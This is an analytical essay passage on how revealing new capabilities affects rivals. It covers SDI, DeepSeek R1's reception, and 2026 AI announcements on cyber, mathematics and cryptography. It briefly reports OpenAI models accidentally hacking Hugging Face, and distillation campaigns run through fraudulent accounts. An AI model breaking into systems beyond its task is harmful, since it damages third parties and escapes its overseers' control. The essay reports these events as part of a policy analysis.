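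Mahnken offers little evidence that the test had an effect in Moscow. He quotes the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that Soviet leaders "treated Reagan's statement as a real threat". Dobrynin was referring to the president's announcement of a missile-defence programme, not the test, and his remark doesn't show whether the perceived threat affected what the Soviets bought.

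How well imposing costs on a rival works also depends on relative wealth. If one economy is three times as large as another and each side spends an extra billion dollars, the poorer side gives up three times as large a share of its income. The United States could therefore outlast the Soviet Union even if it spent more than it forced the Soviets to spend. Mahnken doubts that this would work against China, whose economy is much closer in size to that of the United States, unless each dollar the United States spent forced China to spend considerably more.

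### The Strategic Defense Initiative

President Ronald Reagan's speech of March 1983 led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research weapons that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Admirers credit SDI with frightening the Soviet Union into concessions, or with starting a competition that the Soviet economy could not sustain. Unlike with the F-117, the United States had no working system to reveal, so Soviet leaders had to judge what American laboratories might eventually produce.

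Soviet leaders had reason to take the idea of a missile shield seriously. Former Soviet officials interviewed for the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* said that, by the late 1960s, Moscow wanted its nuclear forces to keep Americans from feeling so secure that they could act in Europe "with impunity". A shield could make Americans feel that secure. Mahnken adds that Soviet leaders knew their economy was in trouble and their country lagged in computers, so they found an expensive race in missile defence especially unattractive.

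At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if SDI research stayed in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they parted without a deal. Supporters of SDI can credit it with drawing out the offer, while critics can blame it for blocking the agreement. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand for limits on SDI as a condition of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the two leaders signed that December. If fear of SDI had been the main reason for his concessions, he probably would not have dropped that demand while the programme continued.

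In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, uses official Soviet papers to trace the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The government was seriously concerned about SDI, but instead of matching the programme, it soon turned to better missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could defeat a shield. Podvig concludes that SDI did not decisively advance arms control and probably complicated it. SDI also failed to discourage the Soviet Union from investing in the missiles that a shield was supposed to make useless.

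Dobrynin's recollections and Podvig's documents are compatible, because leaders can be alarmed by a programme and still choose a cheap response to it. The documents make it hard to believe that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, but they can't rule out that it gave more influence to officials who already wanted to end the competition.

The economy is the obvious alternative explanation for Soviet concessions, but historians disagree about that too. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* describes a dispute in which William Wohlforth, who stressed economic constraints, softened his argument after criticism and conceded that Gorbachev's break with earlier policy was perhaps less sharp than people assume. If the pressure to retreat was already building, SDI explains less of the Soviet concessions.

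Washington got much of what it wanted in the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes the treaty as a triumph of the American idea of strategic stability over the Soviet one. But the Soviet Union was close to collapse by then, so its concessions are poor evidence about the effect of the 1983 speech.

The wider American build-up that supposedly restrained the Soviet Union was also, in part, an escalation in response to it. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes the build-up as largely a reaction to Soviet missile modernization in the 1970s, which had made Americans feel vulnerable.

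### Rivals that quietly do nothing

Historians are likely to undercount deterrence because a rival that speeds up leaves behind budgets, factories and speeches, while one that shelves a plan may leave only a line in a closed file, or nothing if an official decides not to propose it. For the same reason, the discouragement effect that economists describe in patent races would be easy to miss in an arms race.

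Even with this gap in the records, a rival's failure to react isn't enough to show that a disclosure worked. Mahnken argues that China revealed its DF-21D anti-ship missile slowly enough to create doubt among its adversaries without provoking the West into action. That may be right, but the West had many other reasons to react slowly, including trade with China and wars elsewhere. Khrushchev retreated over Berlin in 1961 before the Gilpatric speech, yet someone could easily credit the speech with his retreat.

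Secrecy also distorts the record, because governments may keep successful deceptions classified and the officials who eventually describe them are often the people who ran them. The best evidence of restraint would be a dated document in which the rival cancels or postpones something and cites the disclosure as a reason. None of the cases credited to submarines, stealth or SDI is based on such a document.

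### Revealing a new weapon during a crisis

The unevenness of the historical record is why researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington institute, turned to a formal model. In the 2024 study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, two states bargain in a crisis without knowing each other's full strength. The model gives three situations in which it makes sense to reveal a secret weapon:

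| Purpose | Military balance | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a direct show of force | Revealing side is much stronger | Rival has underestimated the gap and notices the new weapon |
| Reduce the risk of war | Roughly equal | Rival is gambling to avoid a loss and can still reconsider |
| Compensate for setbacks elsewhere | Revealing side looks weaker than before | Rival is still revising its estimate |

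Jensen and colleagues illustrate the first two with an imagined Chinese quarantine of Taiwan. If the United States was confident of its superiority, it could show a new weapon instead of sending more ships and bombers, giving both governments time to find a way out of the crisis. If the two sides were evenly matched and Chinese leaders were taking risks because of trouble at home, the same display might remind them what a war would involve. Their example of the third is Russia, which has reason to advertise new weapons because its army performed badly in Ukraine.

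The risk-reducing case is the least convincing. It assumes that a leader who is gambling out of fear of loss will respond calmly to bad news about the military balance, and Japan's decision for war in 1941 suggests that such a leader may not. Jensen and colleagues recognize part of the difficulty when they say that a risk-reducing display requires extensive intelligence about the rival's leaders and their relations with the armed forces. They also warn that pressure to reveal a weapon can cause escalation or give the rival time to counter it.

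Mahnken is more doubtful about crises in general. He thinks disclosures work better in peacetime, because a new weapon is unlikely to override the political aims that brought two countries to the edge of war. The CSIS study's examples of disclosure over Taiwan are hypothetical, so they cannot settle this disagreement.

The model also implies that a rival cannot tell from a display alone whether it faces a strong state showing its advantage or a weakened one hiding its decline. NATO governments that expect Russia to compensate for its losses in Ukraine have good reason to discount the next missile it shows them, even if that missile works.

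## The American reaction to DeepSeek R1 in 2025

The Pentagon could choose what to reveal about its stealth aircraft and when, but DeepSeek gave away most of its secrets when it released the AI model R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou that started out in computerized trading. Within a week, Americans were comparing R1's release to Sputnik, but much of what looks like the American response was under way before the alarm began.

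### What the release showed

R1, like OpenAI's o1 of September 2024, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed "on par with OpenAI-o1" in mathematics, programming and reasoning. Anyone could download R1's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and build products on them. DeepSeek also sold access to R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens (fragments of words), compared with $60 for o1, according to VentureBeat.

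The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains how DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024. The model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics or programming question, and a program checked which were right. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers that scored above their group's average. On a competition for strong American school students, this raised an early version's score from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek later added some examples to make the reasoning easier to read, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%.

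OpenAI already knew that such a model was possible, but it learned from R1 how small its lead was. Companies with no reasoning model of their own also learned how to build one. The small lead was already partly evident in November 2024, when, as Verdict noted, DeepSeek launched a preview of R1. *Reasoning Revealed* described that preview as comparable to o1's own preview version on several tests. The preview caused no panic, but people outside the industry noticed DeepSeek in January 2025, when its free app reached the top of Apple's download chart.

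### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the alarm was about R1's reported cost. Commentators credited DeepSeek with matching o1 for less than $6 million, but that figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and applies to V3, an older model. V3's final training run used 2.788 million hours of chip time, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted in the report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, mentioned the omission but still gave the figure as the cost of R1.

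DeepSeek first published a training cost for R1 itself in September 2025, in a revised version of its paper in Nature. Turning V3's base model into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. That number is even easier to misread. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that it came on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model.

The full cost of developing R1 was much higher. *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025), an interview with a technology specialist at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, mentions outside estimates of about $100 million, including engineering and other accumulated costs. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021 and had been experimenting on a large supercomputer for years.

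The reported chip-hours are believable, however. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's design and training data that the model should have needed about 2.5 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million on better chips and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). DeepSeek had therefore made a real gain in efficiency, but the reported figure covered only the last stage of the work. William White had made a similar objection to the official cost of HMS Dreadnought, but DeepSeek, unlike the Admiralty, had published the caveat itself.

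### The week of the alarm

On Sunday 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "DeepSeek-R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*). The next day, shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, fell 17%. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest loss in American stock-market history and more than twice the previous record of about $279 billion, according to The Edge Singapore. The Nasdaq fell 3.1% (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*). On Friday, Nvidia was still down 16% for the week (Fortune, 2025).

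Investors who sold Nvidia were betting that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Robert Trager, who developed the race model with Emery-Xu and colleagues, told Meyer that the market expected a "fast follower" to capture much of the gain from AI. If so, staying at the frontier would not be worth paying many times more. Investors thus expected R1 to discourage the leaders, whereas Andreessen's comparison suggested it would spur them on.

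In a speech to House Republicans on 27 January, President Trump said R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also that it could be "very much a positive development" because companies might get the same results for less money, The Hill reported. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called R1 a Sputnik moment that showed why Congress needed to invest in AI. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said it proved Trump was right to revoke President Biden's AI safety rules. Trump had revoked them on the day R1 came out.

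### Spending before and after

The Stargate Project was under way before DeepSeek released R1, so it is part of the baseline rather than a response. OpenAI and its partners announced the venture on 21 January, the day after the release and six days before the market fell. They planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), building had already begun in Texas, which the partners could not have arranged in a day.

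The spending plans of the four largest builders of data centres need a closer comparison. In November 2024 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast their capital spending for 2025, and Data Center Dynamics published the figures. By early February 2025 all four had indicated what they would spend:

| Company | Forecast before R1 ($ billion) | Company's plan after R1 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.4 | more than 100 |
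| Microsoft | 89.9 | 80 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 62.6 | 75 |
| Meta | 52.3 | at least 60 |
| Total | 301 | about 320 |

The total rose by about 6%, though the comparison is rough because Microsoft's figure covers a year ending in June. Microsoft had also announced its $80 billion on 3 January, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says AI is 'the electricity of our age'* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg had published Meta's figure on 24 January, after R1's release but before the market fell. *Why Morgan Stanley says the bull case for AI/cloud capex stocks is 'bolstering'* (2025) reports that the bank raised its forecast for spending growth by only three percentage points, to 32%.

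R1 probably doesn't account for the whole increase, because forecasts were already rising. According to Business Insider, Morgan Stanley raised its estimate for Amazon by 22% in November. Few Americans had heard of DeepSeek then. Executives also gave other reasons for their plans. The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) quotes Andy Jassy of Amazon on "significant signals of demand". Sundar Pichai of Google said he thought cheaper methods like DeepSeek's would add to demand for AI. But these were public statements to investors, and the executives may have left out any fear of DeepSeek because investors would not have liked to hear it.

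R1's effect on spending is best judged against what the companies had already planned, and evidence from early 2025 suggests they mostly kept to those plans. R1 seems slightly more influential if the $320 billion is compared with what some investors expected after the market fell. They thought the companies would cut their budgets, so the spending looks like a defiant response.

OpenAI's next release doesn't show much acceleration either, despite Sam Altman's promise to bring some releases forward. The company launched o3-mini, a new reasoning model, on 31 January, but Altman had already said on 20 December that it would come out around the end of January.

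R1 seems to have had more effect on how companies shared and copied technology. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques. Altman promised a new "open source strategy" for OpenAI, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI 'Arms Race' With China*. In August 2025 the company published its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Under pressure from a free competitor, OpenAI, a leader in the field, gave away more of its work, which makes it easier for others to catch up.

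### Chip controls

A government can try to slow its rival down as well as speed up its own side. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 9 January 2025, Hawkins and Leonard (2025) reported that more restrictions were coming, in *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push*. These restrictions, known as the "diffusion rule", limited how many chips most countries could buy, partly to keep chips from reaching China indirectly.

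By the end of January, after R1's release, Trump's officials were discussing controls on Nvidia's H20, the most advanced chip the company could still sell to China without a licence. Two members of Congress asked for the controls, saying that DeepSeek had used the chip extensively, according to Li (2025), in *US Congress Bans DeepSeek Use in Offices*. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley jointly called for them in February. The lawmakers cited DeepSeek, but the idea was older. In Arab News' *Trump officials discussing tightening curbs on Nvidia's China sales, sources say*, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said that DeepSeek "highlights" an idea that senior officials had discussed "for more than half a year" and that Biden's government had also recommended.

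R1 may have made restricting H20 sales to China more urgent, but the government did not stick to a tougher policy. OPB (2025) reported on 9 April that the White House had backed away from controls that were ready to take effect that week, after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres. Days later Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence after all. In May the government withdrew the diffusion rule, in July it agreed to license the H20 again, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H20.

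Huawei had caused a smaller scare in August 2023 with a phone containing an advanced chip made in China. Members of Congress demanded tighter export controls then too. The Commerce Department issued new controls that October, but it had been preparing them before the phone appeared.

### Congress and the AI Action Plan

The bills that responded most directly to R1 mainly aimed to keep Chinese AI out of the United States. On 29 January, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut American ties with Chinese AI development. In February, two members of the House proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. R1 clearly prompted both bills, but neither would have made American companies build faster, spend more or take more risks.

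Supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI argued that the country needed it to beat China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 in July 2025, so fear of China was not enough to pass whatever the industry wanted.

Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which called for fewer regulations and made "dominance in this global race" its main goal. The passages that Arbel and Tokson quote refer to the space race and mention no Chinese company. Trump had begun removing AI rules on his first day in office, and on 23 January, four days before the market fell, he had given officials 180 days to write the plan. The plan and its deregulation would almost certainly have come without R1, although R1 may have strengthened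 the plan's language about China. The plan also directed the Commerce Department to study Chinese models, and the department published an unflattering evaluation of DeepSeek's that September.

### Did Beijing change course?

DeepSeek had few ties to the Chinese government before it became famous. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January, the day R1 was released and a week before the market fell. Around the same time, the government announced a national fund for AI companies, and the Bank of China promised up to $134 billion in loans to the industry. Goodrich cites these events as signs that China was increasing its commitment to AI, but they came too early to be a response to the world's reaction.

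The attention raised Liang's standing, and in February 2025 he joined the country's best-known entrepreneurs at a meeting with President Xi Jinping. In August the government published detailed plans for "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through the economy that it had launched in March 2024. Support for AI companies thus grew under an existing policy. Goodrich warned that fame could also bring more control, because the Communist Party worries about technologies that might put many people out of work.

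Chinese state media tried to use R1 as a deterrent, whether or not officials influenced the timing of its release. In Goodrich's account, Beijing hoped to discourage further export controls by showing that China could succeed despite them. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* suggests that the government probably coordinated R1's release with those of three other Chinese models before the Lunar New Year. The timing is weak evidence of coordination, since companies that want to finish work before a long holiday would release their products then without government orders.

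The message convinced few people in Washington. Liang himself had said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*), so American supporters of controls could read R1 as a reason to close loopholes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for tighter controls after R1, but he had also done so two weeks before. The later relaxation of controls doesn't show that deterrence worked either, because Nvidia had lobbied hard to keep its Chinese customers.

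### Was it a Sputnik moment?

Yasir Atalan, who also worked on the CSIS model of crisis bargaining, argues in the CSIS commentary that R1 was not a Sputnik moment. DeepSeek still depended on American chips, whereas the Soviet Union had built its rocket largely without American help. AI companies in both countries also learn from each other's published work, so a single release does little to decide the race. Atalan still urges the United States to invest heavily in AI infrastructure and improve its export controls, in case the next Chinese breakthrough does become a Sputnik moment.

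In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Huw Roberts is more sceptical that R1 was such a moment. DeepSeek had obtained its chips before the controls of October 2023 covered them, and Western companies could copy its methods and apply them with more computing power. Roberts reserves the term for China surpassing the United States. That might happen slowly, if Chinese companies made better use of AI throughout the economy, or suddenly, if Chinese researchers succeeded with a different approach such as brain-inspired AI.

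Sputnik itself would not meet this standard, since the Soviet missile lead that Americans feared after the launch never existed. Sputnik became a turning point because Americans believed they had fallen behind. R1 caused similar alarm, so Andreessen's label was fair as a description of the mood.

The comparison with Sputnik was a poor guide to what the government would do. In the year after R1, Congress created no agency like NASA and passed no major spending programme in response. One reason may be that companies were already planning to spend $300 billion a year, so the government had much less to add than in 1957. Another is that Americans could download R1 and test its strengths and weaknesses, whereas they could not inspect Soviet missiles.

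### Who gained from the race story

The Diplomat argues that technology executives had a clear financial interest in portraying AI as an arms race with China, because national security gets the government's attention. On 20 January, the data company Scale AI, which had received Pentagon contracts worth nearly $250 million, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement with the slogan "America Must Win the AI War". The date supports the charge, because the slogan was written before R1 could have alarmed anyone. Executives could then cite DeepSeek as a vivid example for an argument they were already making.

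The industry's interests conflicted. Nvidia wanted to keep selling chips to China, and Andreessen, despite comparing R1 to Sputnik, agreed with Trump that cheaper AI was good news. The largest companies were also spending their own money. Microsoft and Alphabet each lost about $200 billion in market value after they reported slower cloud growth and steep increases in spending, according to The Irish Times. If their executives had only wanted government favours, they could have talked about China without building so much. Their interest in presenting AI as a race is clearer from what they wanted from Washington, such as fewer regulations and more electricity for data centres.

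### The gap by late 2026

R1 changed American estimates of the US lead over China in AI more than it changed the lead itself. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had thought the United States was two to three years ahead. In February 2025, Goodrich put the lead at three to six months. Chinese companies could not have gained two years in a few weeks, so the earlier estimates must have been badly wrong.

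Almost two years later, the strongest models are still American and the best Chinese ones are still some months behind, although China leads in models that anyone can download. Chinese developers have not leapt ahead, as some commentators feared they would. The gap has stayed stable and the lead contestable despite enormous American spending. That money wasn't necessarily wasted, since Chinese developers might have caught up without it.

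Arbel and Tokson argue that leads in AI are short because knowledge leaks, and that a leader who speeds up often makes its competitors speed up too. Their main example is o1. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but its release showed that letting a model reason for longer was worthwhile, and DeepSeek matched it four months later. On this account, R1 was a response to a capability that an American company had revealed. That is plausible, but DeepSeek had published the training algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, so OpenAI may only have sped up work that DeepSeek had already begun.

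Competitors can also learn from a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to distillation campaigns by DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where a competitor needs factories and practical experience as well as ideas. AI developers need chips, too, so America's lead in computing power may last longer than its lead in methods.

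Planned American spending has grown far beyond what Morgan Stanley expected before R1. In November 2024 the bank forecast that the four big companies would invest $336.5 billion in 2026, according to Business Insider. In February 2026 their plans totaled more than $630 billion, Angelo (2026) reported. The difference is weak evidence of DeepSeek's influence, because the plans made just after R1 barely exceeded the forecast, and by 2026 the companies had been through another year of growing demand and competition with each other.

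The risk is that governments create a race by believing they are already in one. Arbel and Tokson see a security dilemma developing, in which each country's investment justifies the other's. They quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who told the armed forces that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI. The race models predict this kind of risk-taking when competitors are close and hostile. R1 helped to convince Americans that their competitor was close, but Hegseth's case for speed, like Stargate and the Action Plan, did not depend on DeepSeek.

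## How rivals answered AI announcements in 2026

DeepSeek let anyone download and test R1. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because it was so good at breaking into software. Most competitors therefore learned of Anthropic's advance but could not examine the model.

### What Anthropic showed and what it withheld

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), credited Mythos Preview with finding thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

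Anthropic described in detail only flaws that programmers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the description of the flaw. The hashes would let it prove later what it had known in April without helping attackers in the meantime. Similarly, the drug company in Kocourek's patent race proves that it has made a breakthrough without showing how.

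Anthropic gave eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview. It offered them up to $100 million worth of use so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. Google develops competing models, so at least one rival could see what Mythos Preview could do. OpenAI was not among the launch partners.

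Anthropic presented the project as a defence of everyone's software, but it also wrote that the new capabilities were another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Officials in Beijing could easily take that as a plan to keep China behind.

### The size of the lead

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and distinguished the skill of finding a flaw from the skill of writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it.

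Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). At the trend's pace, OpenAI was roughly four months behind, though the intervals are wide enough that the true gap could have been much smaller.

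The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one major organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had reportedly already checked it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

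*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

A company with OpenAI's resources could expect to close this lead within months, so the announcement gave it little reason to give up.

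### OpenAI's reply

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) extended a programme for security professionals, launched in February, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those who passed the strictest checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer requests. In a blog post also titled *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, Willison (2026) took GPT-5.4-Cyber to be "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", and added that he had missed the programme's February launch.

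There is good reason to doubt that Anthropic's Mythos announcement explains much of what OpenAI did, because OpenAI had the same basic plan two months earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, set out a plan to help defenders first and offered them $10 million of free use. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day, and Altman said it was the company's first model to reach "high" on its scale of cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026).

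| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Kind of step | Relation to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Launched access programme for defenders | Defensive | Two months earlier |
| 14 April | Expanded the programme and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber | Defensive | Existing plan, possibly hurried |
| Late April | Released GPT-5.5 | More capable model | Too soon to have begun as a response |
| 7 May | Gave some defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defensive | Continued the existing programme |

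Only GPT-5.5 was a large advance in capability, and OpenAI is very unlikely to have begun work on it in response to an announcement made just two weeks earlier. On 14 April the company wrote that it was preparing for stronger models "over the next few months", but it gave no dates, so no one can check whether it later moved a release. Ding concludes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI may well have widened access for defenders sooner because of Mythos, but that gave more people access to existing capabilities and did not speed up the next model.

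In an interview on the podcast Core Memory, which Play Podcasts dates to 21 April, Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". The remark is poor evidence of what he believed, because a chief executive who thought he had fallen behind would be unlikely to tell his customers. But it shows why a competitor may ignore a warning, since one who considers the danger only a sales pitch sees no need to be more careful.

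### Governments and other companies

In June Anthropic released its next models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the latter a model of the same class for general use. The Trump administration ordered the company to bar foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. By October it was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks.

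A little over a week after the order, intelligence agencies warned about AI-powered attacks and urged organizations to use AI to strengthen their defences. In August rival AI companies predicted more frequent and more complicated attacks in a joint letter on cyber defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the letter followed several breaches, including one in July in which OpenAI's models accidentally hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The letter therefore looks more like a response to those breaches than to the April announcement.

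China's response is harder to trace. Its AI companies were already trying to catch up with American ones, so an effort to match Mythos would look much like their earlier work. A government agency that sped up work on its own hacking tools would have no reason to announce it.

### The Navier–Stokes episode

In September 2026 OpenAI said publicly that it had reacted to a rival's apparent progress. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit.

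OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. Since 28 August it had been training a new model that was unusually good at mathematics. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and set the model to work on all the open ones. About 100 AI agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 found a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began. The proof was that a fluid can develop a singularity if a smooth outside force acts on it.

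Solving the mathematics problem cost OpenAI millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Altman confirmed that the company attempted it because of rumours about Anthropic's models, adding that "we were curious if ours could do it too".

The rumour was wrong, so OpenAI, like Britain in 1909, was responding to something its rival had not done. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* traces the rumour's spread to a post on X, viewed 3.4 million times, whose author later said he had no independent information. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had in fact solved a version of the Euler problem with help from several companies' models.

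OpenAI would probably have tried its new model on hard mathematics anyway, since it had started training the model four days before it heard the rumour. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster said OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem. So the rumour seems to have affected which problems OpenAI chose that week and how much computing power it used on them. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the rumour made it train the model faster.

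OpenAI's interest then hurried the mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had wanted more time to make their proofs readable. They published just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours ahead of OpenAI. They cut corners on explaining their work, as states in the race models do on safety. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Buckmaster apologizing that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop".

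The two sides disagree about what OpenAI learned before it found its proof. Buckmaster suspects that it picked up a method as well as a rumour. He and Alpöge had used smooth forcing, in which a gentle outside push acts on the fluid, and he said he knew of almost nobody else working that way. He had also put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and he says he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained its model on them. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he stressed that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and called for an independent investigation.

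OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before the pair published it. It says that it gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, and that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. It conceded that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Both teams also drew heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, so OpenAI's agents could have arrived at forcing without seeing the drafts.

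The dispute also involves authorship. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies trying to remove Alpöge's name from Alpöge's own work and says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. He apologized for the career remark. OpenAI accepts that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force.

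If Buckmaster's suspicion is correct, OpenAI also learned where to look. If OpenAI's account is correct, a false report that a problem had been solved was enough to prompt a search that solved it. Either way, researchers now have a reason to keep quiet about promising work. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that this could reverse centuries of open science.

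### The cryptography disclosures

Three months later, OpenAI and Anthropic decided together how much to reveal about another discovery. Since the summer, they and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

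The Trump administration asked AI companies to pause cryptography research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) attributes the request to the NSA, which wanted to limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency.

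Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use at the time.

The public warnings in December were confusing. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later the NSA urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography at once, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries about older methods. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the agency called these discoveries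 "a significant threat" in one notice, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat in another, issued the same day with two other federal bodies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

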